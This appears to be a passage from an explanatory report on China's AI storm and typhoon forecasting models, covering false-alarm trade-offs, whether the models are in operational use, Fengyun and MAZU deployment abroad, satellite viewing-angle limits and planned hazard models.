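Forecasters hesitate to issue warnings partly because they might be false alarms. Southern Weekly reports that people complain if a predicted downpour doesn't arrive, but if the warning comes too late, mountain villagers can't get out before the flood. Zheng remembers a hailstorm in Beijing on May 31, 2005, that struck without warning and damaged more than 20,000 cars.

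A simple rule weighs the two kinds of error. Taking a precaution pays on average if

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the storm comes, L is the loss that the precaution would prevent, and C is the precaution's cost. If the forecast is right half the time, p is 0.5, so the precaution is worth taking whenever the loss is more than twice the cost.

Suppose a building site would lose 100,000 yuan if a storm caught it unprepared, but could prevent the whole loss by spending 10,000 yuan to stop work and tie everything down. If storms followed 50 of 100 forecasts, acting on every forecast would cost 1 million yuan and prevent losses of 5 million. If the precautions cost 60,000 yuan each time, the total would be 6 million, and the site manager would do better to ignore the forecasts.

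In tests, 40 to 51% of the pixels DDMS marked were false alarms, so it was right roughly half the time. The chance of damage is lower, because convective cloud often passes over without harming anything.

Forecasters can catch more storms by warning on weaker evidence, but they also raise more false alarms. The next table uses invented numbers for 100 damaging storms at building sites like this one, where precautions cost 10,000 yuan. Amounts in the table are in millions of yuan.

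| Policy | Storms caught | Storms missed | False alarms | Cost of precautions | Storm losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Warn on strong evidence | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Warn on weaker evidence | 70 | 30 | 210 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 5.8 |

Warning on weaker evidence is slightly cheaper overall, even though only a quarter of those warnings are right. The 180 extra warnings cost 1.8 million yuan and prevent losses of 2 million. But this assumes that managers respond to every warning. If the false alarms led them to ignore one warning in 20, the saving would disappear.

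When lives are at risk, L is so large that acting can make sense even if the storm probably won't come. Officials also need enough time to act. If a village needs two hours to evacuate, a 48-minute warning is too late, however accurate it is, so to evacuate in time they have to act on an earlier, less certain forecast. They can limit the cost by taking cheap steps four hours ahead, such as clearing drains and putting rescue teams on call, and waiting for stronger evidence before taking expensive ones.

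### Are the two models in daily service?

The CMA has not said publicly that either model runs in daily service. The typhoon model has been tried on Surigae, but there is no such example for the storm model.

DDMS also appears to be still on its way into operational use. In January 2026, Wang Jingsong of NSMC said it would support disaster prevention as the technology and the operational system around it matured, according to 刘's *突破!强对流天气过程可提前4小时预报* (2026). In HKUST's announcement, Su Hui called it a "new reference model for operational forecasting". People's Daily described several other Chinese AI models, including the nowcasting model Fenglei, as already in operational use in January.

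It is also unclear who can use the two models. The Chinese accounts describe them as formally released to the outside world, but none gives a place to download them or view their forecasts. For DDMS, Dai and colleagues have promised the code and posted sample predictions on the code-sharing site GitHub, but samples chosen by the developers are little help in judging the system. If the CMA published each of the released model's storm forecasts as it came out, outsiders could check the model even without its code.

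### Fengyun data and MAZU abroad

Many other countries already use Fengyun data. The conference website lists about 2,700 users of satellite data and products in more than 100 countries and regions, according to Global Times. Cao Xiaozhong, deputy director of the CMA, put the number of countries and regions at 141.

Cao mentioned the 141 in connection with MAZU, China's AI-based early warning system, but the number probably refers to Fengyun services in general. The CMA launched MAZU in July 2025 and adapts it to the needs of individual developing countries. A year before Cao's remark, the system was installed in a handful of countries, including Pakistan, Ethiopia, Solomon Islands, Mongolia and Djibouti, and more than 40 were using it online, according to 环球网 (2025).

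Djibouti, in the Horn of Africa, is getting an upgraded version, MAZU Djibouti 2.0. It produces three-day forecasts every six hours on a 3 km grid, down from 9 km, according to China Daily's *Initiatives boost early weather warnings* (2026). Local staff can issue an alert with one click. China formally delivered the upgrade in July 2026 and expected to finish installing it by the end of the year. A thunderstorm can form and dissipate in the six hours between forecasts, and the storm model's 15-minute updates would help fill that gap.

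In September 2026, Chinese meteorological authorities delivered a customised version of MAZU to Nepal, Global Times reported. The newspaper also said the system had helped relief work after a disaster there that month.

The MAZU-FengYun Satellite AI Box, the CMA's hardware and software package from July 2026, is the most obvious way for the new models to reach other countries. According to Xinhua's *China releases AI toolbox for Fengyun satellite applications* (2026), users can get satellite images over the internet, from their own Fengyun receiving station or through the CMA's satellite broadcasts. Emergency crews can also use the box in the field. Its AI models run locally, so a weather service doesn't need a large computing centre, and the service can combine the satellite data with its own observations.

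The CMA has not announced that it will add the typhoon model or the storm model to the box. Global Times reports only that data from FY-3H and FY-4C should expand it. The storm model would suit the box if it needs as little data as DDMS. At two bytes per pixel, an infrared image of the whole DDMS forecast area is about 2.5 MB, so a connection of 25 kilobits per second could carry one every 15 minutes. Nepal covers less than 1% of that area, so a version for Nepal would also need much less computing, even with a wide margin for storms that drift in from outside.

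### Where there is little radar

Satellite-only prediction adds least where forecasters already have good radar. China has 842 weather radars, according to People's Daily, although *气候变化背景下极端天气的新特征与防御技术对策* (董, 贾 and colleagues, 2025) still lists the uneven spread of observations among the country's serious challenges. Many poorer countries have few or no radars. Their forecasters may have no other detailed information about a storm before it arrives, so even a mediocre satellite forecast can be valuable.

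The lack of radar also makes such a forecast harder to use. In the invented example above, the forecaster could wait for a strong radar echo before warning the public. Without radar, forecasters would have to rely on satellite images and predictions, and more of the model's false alarms would become false warnings. Places with little radar often have few rain gauges too, so it would take longer to find out how often the warnings were right.

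The satellite's position also affects the forecast. FY-4B is above the equator at 105°E and Djibouti is at about 43°E, so from Djibouti the satellite is only about 19° above the horizon. At this angle, a 4 km pixel stretches to about 13 km from east to west. A storm top 14 km high appears some 40 km west of its true position unless software corrects the shift. The satellite's view of Nepal is much better because FY-4B is about 50° above the horizon there.

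The European Meteosat satellite over the Indian Ocean, which the Scripps team used for its model, would be a better source of images for East Africa. The DDMS team would probably have to retrain its system before using them, because the camera is different and African storms are outside the area covered by the system's training data.

No user country seems to have published a test of either new model or figures on how often MAZU's warnings came true. Chalump Oonariya, the Thai co-director of a new Chinese-Thai laboratory for AI weather forecasting, told China Daily that Chinese data and models will improve Thailand's forecasts of droughts and heavy rain. This is a project partner's expectation, and the laboratory will work on forecasts for weeks and months ahead, not on thunderstorms.

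### The planned models

Han Bowei told China Daily that the planned models for rainstorms, sandstorms, heavy fog and cold waves are meant to join the first two in a single monitoring system. DDMS's design would suit some of these hazards better than others.

Fog is nearly as warm as the ground beneath it, so it hardly shows in the 10.8-micrometre channel that DDMS uses. Forecasters usually find it at night by comparing this channel with a mid-wave infrared one. They detect dust by comparing two long-wave channels, because dust absorbs radiation differently in each. A rainstorm model would need better rainfall data from radar, gauges or microwave instruments. Cold waves develop over several days and thousands of kilometres, and Chinese forecasters already predict them three to seven days ahead, according to People's Daily. A four-hour cloud forecast would add little to that.

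The new team of 49 people from 12 institutions will probably do much of the research. The team belongs to the Xu Jianmin Meteorological Satellite Innovation Center, and its tasks include improving the monitoring of extreme weather, 科技日报 reports. FY-4C should give the team better data because it measures temperature and humidity at different heights in more detail. 刘 expects these measurements and the satellite's lightning data to make short-term storm forecasts more accurate. NSMC has not given dates for any of the planned models.
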